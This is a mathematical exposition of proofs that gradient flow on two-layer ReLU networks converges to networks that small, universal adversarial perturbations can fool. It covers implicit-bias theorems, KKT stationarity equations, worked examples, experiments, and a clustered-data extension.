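# Proofs that gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks converges to non-robust networks

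## The claim and the tools behind it

A small change to the input can change a trained neural network's output. For example, an image classifier that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it after a change too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2013. Many groups have since built attacks that find them and defences meant to remove them, but researchers still don't agree on why they exist.

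Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can produce a non-robust two-layer ReLU network even when a robust one exists, so the task alone cannot always explain the lack of robustness. They described training sets for which some network keeps its answers under every small change to the training inputs. They then proved that gradient flow, an idealised form of the standard training method, converges to a non-robust network on these sets once it fits the data. The result holds for any number of neurons and any starting point. Other groups have since proved related theorems for other kinds of data, and nearly all of this work relies on a few definitions and one general theorem about where training converges.

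### The network and its training

A two-layer ReLU network takes an input $x$ made of $d$ numbers and returns

$$N_\theta(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Each of the $m$ terms is a neuron. Its weight vector $w_j$ and bias $b_j$ define a hyperplane in input space, called the neuron's hinge. On one side of the hinge the neuron is active and its output grows linearly with distance from the hinge, and on the other side it outputs zero. The size of the output weight $v_j$ determines how strongly the neuron's output counts, and its sign determines for which class. The sign of $N_\theta(x)$ gives the predicted class. The vector $\theta$ contains all the weights and biases, and $\|\theta\|$ is its Euclidean length.

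Training uses $n$ examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i=\pm1$. The margin of an example is $q_i=y_iN_\theta(x_i)$, which is positive exactly when the network classifies the example correctly. The margin measures the network's output, not a distance in input space, and much of what follows depends on that difference. The loss is the sum of the penalties $\ell(q_i)$ over the examples, where $\ell(q)=e^{-q}$ (the exponential loss) or $\ell(q)=\log(1+e^{-q})$ (the logistic loss). Both penalties shrink as the margin grows but never reach zero, so a network that already classifies every example correctly can still lower its loss by enlarging its margins.

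Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The parameters $\theta$ move continuously in the direction $-\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the total loss. The ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, has no derivative at zero, so the theory uses the Clarke subdifferential, which is the convex hull of the limits of gradients at nearby points. For the ReLU at zero, this is the interval $[0,1]$.

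The network is also homogeneous. Multiplying every parameter by a positive number $a$ multiplies each neuron's input and each output weight by $a$, so the output scales by $a^2$. Biases in the hidden layer preserve this property because they scale along with the weights. A bias on the output, or in the later layers of a deeper network, would break it.

### How robust a network could be

The robustness radius of a network at an input is the Euclidean length of the smallest change that flips its answer. The theorems mostly concern inputs of norm $\sqrt d$, or close to it, which is the norm when each coordinate has size about 1. Two such inputs are at most $2\sqrt d$ apart. A network that classifies two training examples with opposite labels correctly must change its answer somewhere on the straight line between them, so its radius at either example is at most $2\sqrt d$, and a radius of order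 $\sqrt d$ is the best possible. Vardi and colleagues call a network $\sqrt d$-robust if no perturbation much smaller than $\sqrt d$ (formally, of size $o(\sqrt d)$) flips the answer at any of the given inputs. For example, when $d=10{,}000$, an input has length 100, and a perturbation of length 3, spread evenly, changes each coordinate by 0.03.

If points with opposite labels lie close together, no classifier that fits them can be robust at a large radius, whatever the training method. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) make this point in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* to justify their choice of well-separated data, because one can see the effect of training itself only on such data.

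Earlier theoretical work on fragility took two approaches, neither of which analyzed training. The first studied random weights. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that when each layer is much narrower than the one before, most draws of Gaussian weights give a network whose output can be flipped, for most inputs $x$ in $d$ dimensions, by a perturbation of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$. For inputs of norm $\sqrt d$, that length is constant up to logarithmic factors. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri, Gidel and Tachet des Combes extended the result to two-layer networks in general, and Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended it to many networks of constant depth. But training changes the weights, so a property of random weights may not hold afterward. Daniely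 and Schacham did find experimentally that perturbations a few units long could flip the outputs of trained networks on handwritten digits of norm 28, but their theorem doesn't cover those networks. The second approach relates robustness to the number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, assumed noisy labels and a broad class of input distributions. They proved that any function with $P$ parameters that fits $n$ examples below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant, or steepest slope, of at least about $\sqrt{nd/P}$. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes about $nd$ parameters, compared with $n$ for fitting it at all. For arbitrary distributions, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a weaker bound of order $\sqrt{n/P}$, under which about $n$ parameters may be enough, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) credits Das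 and colleagues with an extension to common classification losses. These bounds limit what small networks can do, but leave open whether training will find a smooth function when there are more than enough parameters. Bubeck and Sellke expected that a version without label noise would have to study the dynamics of learning.

### Where gradient flow ends up

Many settings of the parameters fit the same training set, but gradient flow reaches only some of them. This tendency is called the method's implicit bias, because it isn't written into the loss. Two papers describe it precisely for homogeneous networks. Lyu and Li (2019) proved most of the result in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) closed a gap in it in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*.

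Suppose gradient flow on the exponential or logistic loss reaches, at some moment, a total loss below $\ell(0)$. Then the loss goes to zero, $\|\theta\|$ goes to infinity, and the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ converges. The limit is the direction of a KKT point of the parameter-space max-margin problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

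A KKT point satisfies the constraints and the first-order (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions for a minimum. It corresponds to a point of zero gradient in a problem without constraints.

The threshold $\ell(0)$ is 1 for the exponential loss and $\ln 2$ for the logistic loss. Since the total loss is a sum of positive terms, a total below $\ell(0)$ forces every single term below $\ell(0)$, and so every margin is positive. (Frei and colleagues average the loss over the examples and take the logarithm to base 2, and the threshold becomes $1/n$ for both losses.)

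The reason the theorem holds is worth following, because the stationarity equations come straight out of it. For a two-layer network and the exponential loss, Lyu and Li track the quantity

$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\log(1/L(\theta))}{\|\theta\|^2}.$$

The numerator differs from the smallest margin by at most $\log n$, so as $\|\theta\|$ grows $\tilde\gamma$ becomes indistinguishable from the smallest margin divided by $\|\theta\|^2$, the normalised margin. Now split the motion of $\theta$ into a part that lengthens it and a part that turns it. With $s=\log\|\theta\|$ as the clock and $\hat\theta=\theta/\|\theta\|$ as the direction, they obtain

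$$\frac{d\log\tilde\gamma}{ds}\;\ge\;2\left\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{ds}\right\|^2 .$$

So $\tilde\gamma$ never falls, and it rises whenever the direction turns. It is also bounded above, because parameters of length 1 can produce only bounded outputs on a finite training set. The right-hand side therefore has a finite integral even though $s$ runs to infinity, so there are arbitrarily late times at which the direction hardly turns. At these times the velocity of the flow, $\sum_i e^{-q_i}\nabla q_i$, points almost exactly along $\theta$. This alignment is the first-order condition of the max-margin problem, with the weights $e^{-q_i}$ as multipliers. Examples whose normalised margins stay above the smallest drop out of this condition in the limit, because their weights become negligible relative to the largest.

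This argument covers every limit point of the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ but does not rule out that the direction circles forever. Lyu and Li give a smooth homogeneous function, modelled on the "Mexican hat", for which gradient flow does circle. Ji and Telgarsky showed that this cannot happen for functions that are definable in the sense of mathematical logic, a class that includes ReLU networks and excludes functions that oscillate endlessly. For definable functions, the direction traces a curve of finite length and therefore converges.

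The theorem places no condition on the width, the data or the initialisation, but it requires the loss to fall below the threshold at some point during training and does not guarantee that this happens. The conclusion concerns the limit of infinite time, which training approaches very slowly.

The parameters diverge to infinity, but their limiting direction is enough to determine robustness. By homogeneity, $N_{a\theta}(x)=a^2N_\theta(x)$ for $a>0$, so $\theta$ and $a\theta$ classify every input the same way and have the same decision boundary and robustness radius everywhere. If every KKT point is a non-robust network, then so is the limit of training. The trained network is also non-robust after some finite time, because if the limit network's output on a perturbed input has strictly the wrong sign, then by continuity the trained network's output has the same wrong sign from some moment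 on.

### The stationarity equations

For the two-layer network the first-order conditions say that there are numbers $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n\ge0$, the multipliers, such that for every neuron $j$

$$w_j=\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i\,y_i\,v_j\,\sigma'_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad\qquad b_j=\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i\,y_i\,v_j\,\sigma'_{ij}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly example $i$ constrains the solution. It is zero unless the example has margin exactly 1, so examples with larger margins contribute nothing. All neurons share the same multipliers.

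The factor $\sigma'_{ij}$ is the slope of the ReLU at $w_j\cdot x_i+b_j$. It is 1 if neuron $j$ is active on example $i$ and 0 if the example lies strictly on the inactive side. If the example sits on the hinge, $\sigma'_{ij}$ may be any number in $[0,1]$, and the proof by Vardi and colleagues works for every such value. Examples on hinges need not be coincidences, because small parameter norms can favour solutions that have them, as the example below illustrates.

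It follows that every $w_j$ lies in the span of the training data. Any initial component of a weight vector orthogonal to all the examples becomes negligible relative to $\|\theta\|$ in the limit. A perturbation orthogonal to all the examples therefore doesn't change the limit network's output, and the harmful perturbations are combinations of the examples.

The bias has no freedom of its own either. Its equation has the same coefficients as the equation for $w_j$, with each $x_i$ replaced by 1. Putting the two together gives the input to neuron $j$ at an arbitrary point $x$:

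$$w_j\cdot x+b_j=\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i\,y_i\,v_j\,\sigma'_{ij}\,(x_i\cdot x+1).$$

At a training example, the sum therefore depends on the inner products between examples. An example with norm $\sqrt d$ has inner product $d$ with itself. If the inner products between different examples are much smaller than this, one can estimate the sum without knowing the multipliers, which is why the theorems bound $\rho$, the largest absolute inner product between different examples or cluster centres.

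### Why a large margin is not a large distance

For a linear classifier $w\cdot x$, the max-margin problem yields the most robust solution. The distance from $x_i$ to the decision boundary is $y_i\,w\cdot x_i/\|w\|$, the margin divided by the parameter norm. Minimizing $\|w\|$ while keeping every margin at least 1 therefore maximizes the smallest distance.

Lyu and Li observed that a ReLU network's normalised margin, divided by a Lipschitz constant, is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. They suggested that longer training might make networks more robust, and measured noticeable improvements in convolutional networks on standard image sets. These improvements do not conflict with the fragility theorems, because a lower bound can rise and still be far below $\sqrt d$.

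Vardi and colleagues give an example in which margin and distance pull in opposite directions. Take $d$ training points $x_i=\sqrt d\,e_i$, one along each coordinate axis, with label $+1$ for the first half and $-1$ for the rest. Consider two networks with one neuron for each example and output weights $v_j=y_j$:

| | Sturdy network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| $w_j$ | $2x_j/d$ | $x_j/d$ |
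| $b_j$ | $-1$ | $0$ |
| Margin on every example | 1 | 1 |
| $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ | $2d+4$ | $d+1$ |
| Perturbation that flips an example | at least $\sqrt d/2$ | $2\sqrt2$ is enough |

In the sturdy network, each example activates its own neuron and lies $\sqrt d/2$ away from the hinge of every other. A smaller perturbation leaves the other neurons inactive and cannot turn off the example's own. The fragile network achieves the same margins with smaller weights and no bias, so it is the better solution to the max-margin problem. But without a bias, every example lies exactly on the hinge of every neuron except its own. Adding $4/d$ times the sum of all the negative examples to a positive example therefore flips the sign of the output, and this perturbation has length $2\sqrt2$ in any dimension. It raises the input of each of the $d/2$ negative neurons from 0 to only $4/d$, but together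 they subtract 2 from the output, which drops from $1$ to $-1$. With $d=10{,}000$, the sturdy network withstands every perturbation shorter than 50, while one shorter than 3 can make the fragile network misclassify an example.

The norm favours the fragile network more strongly than the table shows. Multiplying a neuron's $w_j$ and $b_j$ by a positive number and dividing $v_j$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. When each network is rescaled to minimise its norm, the squared norms fall to about $2d$ for the sturdy network and $2\sqrt d$ for the fragile one. The large negative bias that keeps the hinges away from the data adds substantially to the parameter norm, which does not take the resulting distance into account.

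One can also check directly that gradient flow never converges to the sturdy network. The training points are linearly independent, so the only way to write the network's weight vector $w_j=2x_j/d$ as a combination of them is with coefficient $2/d$ on $x_j$. The bias equation then requires $b_j=2/d$, but the network has $b_j=-1$, and rescaling cannot change the sign. The fragile network is not an exact KKT point either, because its bias would have to be $1/d$. The example therefore illustrates the tendency without proving where training ends.

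### KKT points need not be optimal

Gradient flow on ReLU networks does not always find the network with the largest normalised margin. The KKT conditions are necessary for an optimum, but they are not sufficient because the constraints are not convex.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, show how badly gradient flow can fail to maximise the margin. Their example has two neurons, no biases and two training points, $(1,\tfrac14)$ and $(-1,\tfrac14)$, both with label $+1$. If the first neuron starts out active on both points, with a positive output weight, and the second on neither, then the second has zero gradient and never moves. The first must fit both points, which lie in nearly opposite directions, and it converges in direction to $w_1=(0,2)$, $v_1=2$. This KKT point has a squared parameter norm of 8, while a network with a separate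 neuron for each point reaches the same margins with a squared norm of about 3.9. The KKT point is not even a local optimum, since using the second neuron to produce a little of the output lowers the norm. Standard random initialisations lead to this outcome with constant probability. As the angle between the two inputs approaches 180 degrees, the ratio between the norm that gradient flow reaches and the smallest possible norm grows without limit.

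In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, a KKT point is a local optimum, though perhaps not a global one, if no training example lies exactly on any neuron's hinge at that point. That condition is hard to rely on here because examples can easily end up on hinges.

A proof of fragility therefore cannot assume that training maximises the margin. It has to cover every KKT point, including suboptimal ones, and can use little beyond the constraints and the stationarity equations. Vardi and colleagues take this approach in their proof for nearly orthogonal training points, so they don't need to know which KKT point gradient flow has reached.

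## Nearly orthogonal training points

Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to non-robust networks when the training points are nearly orthogonal. They assume that all $n$ points have norm $\sqrt d$ and that the largest absolute inner product between two different points, $\rho$, is much smaller than $d$. Random points in a high-dimensional space typically meet this condition. Two random points on the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ have an inner product of typical size $\sqrt d$, so at $d=10{,}000$ the angle between them is usually within about a degree of a right angle.

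The labels may be arbitrary, as long as neither class is too rare, so the data need not contain any pattern that a network could learn. Without one, fitting the training set amounts to memorising it, and the question is whether gradient flow memorises it robustly.

### A robust network exists

The points do not have to be close to orthogonal for a robust network to exist. It is enough that every inner product between different examples is at most $c'd$ in absolute value, for some constant $c'<1$. Vardi and colleagues then give the network one neuron per example, with

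$$v_j=y_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{2x_j}{d(1-c')},\qquad b_j=-\frac{1+c'}{1-c'}.$$

A neuron's input at its own example is $\frac{2}{1-c'}-\frac{1+c'}{1-c'}=1$. At any other example the first term is at most $\frac{2c'}{1-c'}$, so the input is at most $-1$ and the neuron outputs zero. The network therefore outputs $y_i$ at $x_i$.

Each weight vector has length $\frac{2}{\sqrt d(1-c')}$, so a perturbation of length $(1-c')\sqrt d/4$ changes the input of any neuron by at most $\tfrac12$. The example's own neuron stays active, the others stay inactive, and the output keeps its sign. The robustness radius is larger than $(1-c')\sqrt d/4$ at every training example, which is the best possible order. (The same calculation works for any length below $(1-c')\sqrt d/2$, and for orthogonal points this is the $\sqrt d/2$ of the earlier example.)

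With probability approaching 1 as $d$ grows, random points satisfy the condition that all pairwise inner products are below $d/2$, even if $n$ is as large as some fixed power of $d$. To prove this, Vardi and colleagues rotate one point of a pair onto the first coordinate axis, so that the inner product depends only on the other point's first coordinate. That coordinate has a known distribution, and adding up the failure probabilities over all pairs bounds the chance that any pair fails. The same argument gives the sharper bound $\sqrt d\log d$ on the inner products. Robust networks therefore exist for much larger random training sets than the fragility theorem covers.

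The construction needs $n$ neurons, so it has $n(d+2)$ parameters. This is about as many as Bubeck and Sellke found necessary for fitting noisy labels smoothly. A wider network can implement the same construction by setting the weights of the extra neurons to zero.

As in the orthogonal example, this network's negative biases violate the stationarity equations, so gradient flow never converges to it. The main theorem also rules out convergence to any other robust network.

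### Every KKT point is fragile

Let $c$ be the smaller class's share of the examples, and suppose that

$$n\;\le\;\frac{d+1}{3(\rho+1)}.$$

Vardi and colleagues prove that for every KKT point of the parameter-space max-margin problem there is a vector

$$z=\eta\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i,\qquad \eta>0,\qquad \|z\|=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2n}}\right),$$

such that $N_\theta(x_i-z)\le-1$ for every positive example and $N_\theta(x_i+z)\ge1$ for every negative one. The unperturbed outputs are exactly $1$ and $-1$, so the perturbation fully reverses each of them.

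The length of the perturbation depends on how many examples the size condition allows. If $\rho$ stays bounded as $d$ grows, $n$ can be proportional to $d$, and with balanced classes a perturbation of constant length flips the classification of every example. The robust network withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. Random points have $\rho$ up to about $\sqrt d\log d$, which limits $n$ to the order of $\sqrt d/\log d$. The perturbation then has length about $d^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is still much smaller than $\sqrt d$, but the gap grows more slowly with $d$. With only a handful of examples, the bound on the perturbation's length is itself of order $\sqrt d$, so the theorem does not show that the network is non-robust.

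The theorem holds for any number of neurons, so making the network wider cannot prevent the fragility, even though a robust network exists with at least $n$ neurons. With fewer than $n$ neurons, the trained network is still fragile, but the construction above no longer proves that a robust network of that width exists, so the fragility may not be due to training. The theorem also holds for any starting point, provided the loss falls below the threshold at some time during training. Under the size condition, two neurons are always enough to fit the data.

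The same vector $z$, up to sign, works on every training example. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described such universal perturbations in 2017 for trained image classifiers. In the theorem, the direction and length of $z$ depend only on the training set. One can therefore compute, from the training data alone, a perturbation that works against every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could converge to, whatever its width or starting point. This matches the transferability observed in real networks, where an adversarial example made for one network is often misclassified by others trained on the same task.

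Vardi and colleagues assume that every input has norm exactly $\sqrt d$, mostly for convenience, and believe that roughly equal norms would be enough. A more serious restriction is that they prove fragility only at the training points. Extending the result to new test points required a different data model.

### The limit on exactly orthogonal points

The earlier training set has one point $\sqrt d\,e_i$ on each axis, and half of its labels are positive. Neither the robust network nor the non-robust, bias-free one is a KKT point, so comparing them did not show where gradient flow converges.

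For this data set one can solve the equations by hand. Let $P(x)$ be the sum of the inner products $x_i\cdot x$ over the positive examples and $Q(x)$ the same sum over the negative ones. Consider the network

$$N(x)=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{3P(x)-Q(x)}{4d}+\frac14\right)-\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{3Q(x)-P(x)}{4d}+\frac14\right).$$

The network has only two neurons, one for each class. At a positive training point, $P=d$ and $Q=0$, so the positive neuron outputs $1$ and the negative neuron's input is $0$. Every example therefore has margin 1 and lies on the boundary where the opposing neuron switches on.

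The stationarity equations hold with the same multiplier for all examples. For the positive neuron, we can take $\sigma'=1$ on the positive examples, where it is active, and $\sigma'=\tfrac13$ on the negative examples, where its input is zero. Each positive example then has coefficient $\frac{3}{4d}$ and each negative example has coefficient $-\frac{1}{4d}$, matching the formula. These coefficients sum to $\frac d2\cdot\frac{3}{4d}-\frac d2\cdot\frac1{4d}=\frac14$, which equals the bias, as required. The negative neuron works the same way. Once each neuron's inner and outer weights are balanced, the network is an exact KKT point. In a wider network, several neurons proportional to one another can replace each of the two.

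| | Sturdy network | Bias-free network | KKT network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | $d$ | $d$ | 2 |
| Squared parameter norm after rescaling | about $2d$ | $2\sqrt d$ | $\sqrt6\approx2.4$ |
| Perturbation that reverses an output | at least $\sqrt d/2$ | $2\sqrt2$ | $2$ |

At $d=10{,}000$ the squared norms are about 20,000, 200 and 2.4. Using one neuron for a whole class is far cheaper in parameter norm than using one neuron per example, and this is also what makes the network fragile. Wherever both neurons are active, the network's output is

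$$N(x)=\frac{P(x)-Q(x)}{d}=\frac{u\cdot x}{d},\qquad u=\sum_i y_ix_i,$$

so its decision boundary near the data is the hyperplane $u\cdot x=0$. The vector $u$ is a sum of $d$ orthogonal vectors of length $\sqrt d$ and has length $d$. Every training point has $|u\cdot x_i|=d$ and so lies at distance exactly 1 from the boundary, although the nearest point of the other class is $\sqrt{2d}$ away.

When the training points are nearly orthogonal, the perturbation that reverses the network's outputs is the difference between the mean of the positive examples and the mean of the negative ones. The network classifies an input by comparing it with these two means. The means of many nearly orthogonal points are close to the origin, and therefore to each other, so adding the small vector from an example's own class mean to the other is enough to change its class.

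This example has $n=d$, while the theorem allows at most $(d+1)/3$ orthogonal points. Repeating the calculation with points on only $n$ of the axes, again half of them positive, gives a robustness radius of exactly $\sqrt{d/n}$ and a full reversal at $2\sqrt{d/n}$. The theorem's dependence on $d$ and $n$ therefore cannot be improved. With two examples, the radius is $\sqrt{d/2}$, half the distance between them, and no classifier can do better. With four, it is $\sqrt d/2$, which equals the radius guaranteed for the robust network. With more than four, the KKT network's radius is smaller than that guarantee.

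### How the proof works

Without exact orthogonality one can no longer solve the equations, and the proof has to work with estimates. Call a neuron positive or negative according to the sign of its output weight. For each example, define

$$a_i^+=\sum_{j:\,v_j>0}\lambda_i v_j^2\sigma'_{ij},\qquad a_i^-=\sum_{j:\,v_j<0}\lambda_i v_j^2\sigma'_{ij}.$$

These numbers measure how much example $i$ contributes to the positive and to the negative neurons. Since they are sums over all neurons, the argument does not depend on the width of the network.

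The proof first shows that every example has margin exactly 1. Suppose some example has a larger margin. Its multiplier is then zero, so it contributes nothing to any weight vector, and the network's output on it comes entirely from the other examples. Each of these contributes only through its inner product with this example, which is at most $\rho$, plus 1 for the bias. The output can therefore exceed 1 only if at least one of the numbers $a_i^\pm$ exceeds $\frac{1}{n(\rho+1)}$, which is at least $\frac{3}{d+1}$ by the size condition.

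Let $\alpha$ be the largest of all these numbers, and suppose that it is $a_r^+$ for some example $r$ (the other case is the mirror image). Could $r$ be a negative example? A negative example that contributes to a positive neuron lowers that neuron's input at its own location, by $d+1$ times its coefficient. The neuron can still be active or on its hinge there only if the other examples make up for this through their small inner products. Summing over the positive neurons gives

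$$a_r^+\;\le\;\frac{n(\rho+1)}{d+1}\,\alpha\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{3},$$

which contradicts the choice of $r$. So $r$ is a positive example. Through the positive neurons it contributes $(d+1)\alpha$ to its own output. The other examples can reduce this by at most $n(\rho+1)\alpha$ through the positive neurons and by the same amount again through the negative ones. Hence

$$N_\theta(x_r)\;\ge\;\alpha\bigl(d+1-2n(\rho+1)\bigr)\;\ge\;\alpha\,\frac{d+1}{3}\;>\;1.$$

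But $r$ has a positive multiplier, so its margin is exactly 1, which is a contradiction. The factor 3 in the size condition comes from this step.

Next, consider how the neurons respond to a move along $u=\sum_i y_ix_i$. The stationarity equation for $w_j$ gives

$$w_j\cdot u=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i\sigma'_{ij}\,(y_ix_i\cdot u),\qquad y_ix_i\cdot u\;\ge\;d-n\rho\;>\;0.$$

The bound on $y_ix_i\cdot u$ holds because example $i$ has inner product $d$ with its own term in the sum and at most $\rho$ in absolute value with each of the others. So $w_j\cdot u$ is either zero or has the same sign as $v_j$. Subtracting a positive multiple of $u$ from a positive example therefore cannot raise the input of any positive neuron or lower the input of any negative one. The same vector $u$ works for every example.

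The remaining difficulty is that the negative neurons may be inactive at the example, and raising an inactive neuron's input does not change its output until the input passes zero. Vardi and colleagues therefore split the perturbation into two stages, $\eta=\eta_1+\eta_2$.

If a neuron is strictly inactive at $x_i$, then $\sigma'_{ij}=0$ and $x_i$ contributes nothing to its weights. Its input at $x_i$ comes only from the small inner products with other examples, so it cannot be far below zero:

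$$w_j\cdot x_i+b_j\;\ge\;-(\rho+1)\,|v_j|\sum_l\lambda_l\sigma'_{lj}.$$

Moving along $-u$ raises the same input by at least $(d-n\rho)|v_j|\sum_l\lambda_l\sigma'_{lj}$ per unit of $\eta$. The two expressions contain the same sum, so setting $\eta_1=\frac{\rho+1}{d-n\rho}$ brings every negative neuron to its threshold, whatever the size of its weights.

From there on, every further rise in the inputs of the negative neurons lowers the network's output. The output starts at 1 and has to fall by 2, so the second stage needs

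$$\eta_2\,(d-n\rho)\sum_i a_i^-\;\ge\;2.$$

This calls for a lower bound on the sum. It comes from the negative examples, which the network must also classify with margin 1. Only the negative neurons can make the output negative, and therefore each negative example satisfies

$$(d+1)\,a_i^-+(\rho+1)\sum_{l\ne i}a_l^-\;\ge\;1.$$

There are at least $cn$ negative examples, so adding up their inequalities and using the size condition gives $\sum_i a_i^- \ge \frac67\cdot\frac{cn}{d+1}$. Because the network classifies the negative examples correctly, its negative neurons must be strong enough for a perturbation to flip the classification of the positive examples. This guarantee is weaker when one class is rare, which is why the bound depends on $c$.

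It follows that $\eta$ is of order $\frac1{cn}$. The vector $u$ has length at most $\sqrt{2nd}$, so the perturbation has length of order $\frac{1}{cn}\sqrt{nd}=\frac{\sqrt d}{c\sqrt n}$. The factor $\sqrt n$ appears in the denominator because the effects of the $n$ examples on the output add up in proportion to $n$, while the length of a sum of $n$ nearly orthogonal vectors grows only like $\sqrt n$.

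The constants in the proof are loose. Vardi and colleagues prove the bound $\|z\|\le18\sqrt{2d}/(c\sqrt n)$, which is about 88 for balanced classes of orthogonal points with $n=d/3$. The proof's $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ give a length of about 8.7 in the same case. For the exact KKT network computed above, a length of $2\sqrt3\approx3.5$ is enough.

### Restricting the conditions to the margin

The size condition excludes most training sets of interest. It keeps $n$ below about $d/3$ at best, and it rules out clustered data because points in the same cluster have large inner products. Vardi and colleagues therefore add a corollary that places conditions only on the examples whose margin in the trained network is exactly 1. These examples must have norm $\sqrt d$ and satisfy the size condition among themselves, and each class must make up at least a fraction $c$ of them. There can be any number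 of other training points, with any norms, and they can be clustered.

The proof needs almost no change, because examples with larger margins contribute nothing to the weights and biases. It can skip the step showing that all margins equal 1, because the corollary covers only examples with margin 1. The perturbation has the same form and the same bound on its length, but $n$ is now the number of examples on the margin.

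The corollary has a wider scope, but its conclusion applies only to the examples on the margin. The perturbation is now the label-weighted sum of those examples, which may differ between trained networks, so the corollary does not give a single perturbation that transfers between all of them. One can check the condition only after training, and Frei and colleagues point out that it is unclear in advance when it is likely to hold.

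### Experiments

Vardi and colleagues tested whether networks are still fragile when the theorem no longer applies. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on random points from the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ with random labels, varying the dimension $d$ from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100. For each dimension they used $n=d^\alpha$ examples with $\alpha=0.5$, $0.8$, $1$, $1.2$ and $1.5$, so at $d=1{,}000$ the training sets ranged from about 32 to about 32,000 examples. Of these exponents, the theorem covers only $\alpha=0.5$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The networks had 1,000 neurons, and each setting was run with five random seeds.

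Vardi and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent in batches of 5,000, which is ordinary gradient descent for the smaller training sets. They used the exponential loss and trained until it fell below $10^{-30}$, where every margin is at least 69, far more than correct classification requires. Because the gradients become tiny as the loss falls, they started with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and multiplied it by 1.1 every 100 steps. The logistic loss and Gaussian inputs gave similar results. They released no code for these simulations but describe the settings in full.

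Such long training is necessary because ordinary gradient descent approaches its limit extremely slowly. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) measured the rate for two neurons with fixed output weights and two training examples, at $-1$ and $1$ on a line, which is about the smallest possible case. Here the limit is as robust as it can be, with the decision boundary at 0, halfway between the examples. Gradient descent converges to this limit, but for almost every starting point the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only like $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps.

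The boundary approaches its limit slowly because, once each neuron is active on only one of the examples, the boundary lies at $(b_2-b_1)/(w_1-w_2)$. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting point, and the denominator grows only like $\ln t$. Increasing the learning rate during training can avoid this delay, though Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that very large steps can overshoot in non-linear networks or permanently deactivate neurons. Their result concerns a robust limit, so it does not show how soon the fragility of a non-robust limit appears in training. It does mean that the networks in these experiments are much closer to their limit than networks trained for the usual time.

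No trained network reaches the limit exactly, so Vardi and colleagues counted an example as on the margin if its margin was at most 10% above the smallest one. They summed these examples, weighted by their labels, and searched along this direction for the shortest perturbation that flipped the network's classification of all of them. Its length was much smaller than $\sqrt d$ in every setting, including those with many more examples than dimensions. This may understate how non-robust the networks are, because individual examples may flip under shorter perturbations, and another direction may need a shorter one.

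With $\alpha=0.5$ every example was on the margin, as the theorem predicts. With larger training sets at least 92% were, so one short vector flipped the network's predictions on almost the whole training set. The corollary does not explain the results for large $n$, because it allows arbitrarily many examples only if few of them are on the margin, and at $\alpha=1.5$ the number on the margin is far larger than $d$. The experiments therefore show fragility where neither the theorem nor the corollary applies. Vardi and colleagues conjecture that the size condition is mostly a technical requirement of their proof and can be relaxed significantly.

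In a separate experiment with $n=d$, the length of the shortest perturbation hardly changed as the width varied from 100 to 8,000 neurons. The narrowest networks had too few neurons for the one-neuron-per-example construction at the higher dimensions. The widest had at least eight times as many as it needs, but gradient descent still did not find a noticeably more robust solution.

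## Clustered data and fresh test points

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues applies only to points in the training set, but people who study or attack classifiers usually care about new inputs. It also requires fewer training examples than input dimensions, so the fragility could be a by-product of high dimension. Overfitting, for example, can be harmless when the dimension exceeds the number of examples and harmful when it does not. Frei and colleagues remove both limitations by assuming that the data form clusters. Their theorems cover new points from the same clusters and allow training sets much larger than the dimension.

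Clustered data also give each new point a correct label, that of its cluster, which the arbitrary labels of the earlier theorem did not. Frei and colleagues prove that gradient flow, once it fits the training data, converges to a network that classifies almost all new points correctly. They also prove that perturbing these points by a single short vector flips the network's answer on almost all of them.

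### The data model

The data have $k$ cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$, each of norm $\sqrt d$ and each with a label $y_q=\pm1$. To draw an example, pick one of the centres uniformly at random, add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, and keep the centre's label. (This $\sigma$ is a noise level and has nothing to do with the ReLU slope $\sigma'_{ij}$.)

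The noise has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so at $\sigma=1$ a typical example is about as far from its centre as the centre is from the origin. The clusters still stay distinct because random noise in a high-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to any fixed direction. The noise's inner product with a centre is typically about $\sigma\sqrt d$, while the centre's inner product with itself is $d$.

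Frei and colleagues take $\sigma$ to be at most 1 and require, in what they call Assumption 2.2, that

$$k\,(\rho+\Delta+1)\;\le\;\frac{d-\Delta+1}{10},\qquad \Delta=4\sigma\sqrt d\,\ln d.$$

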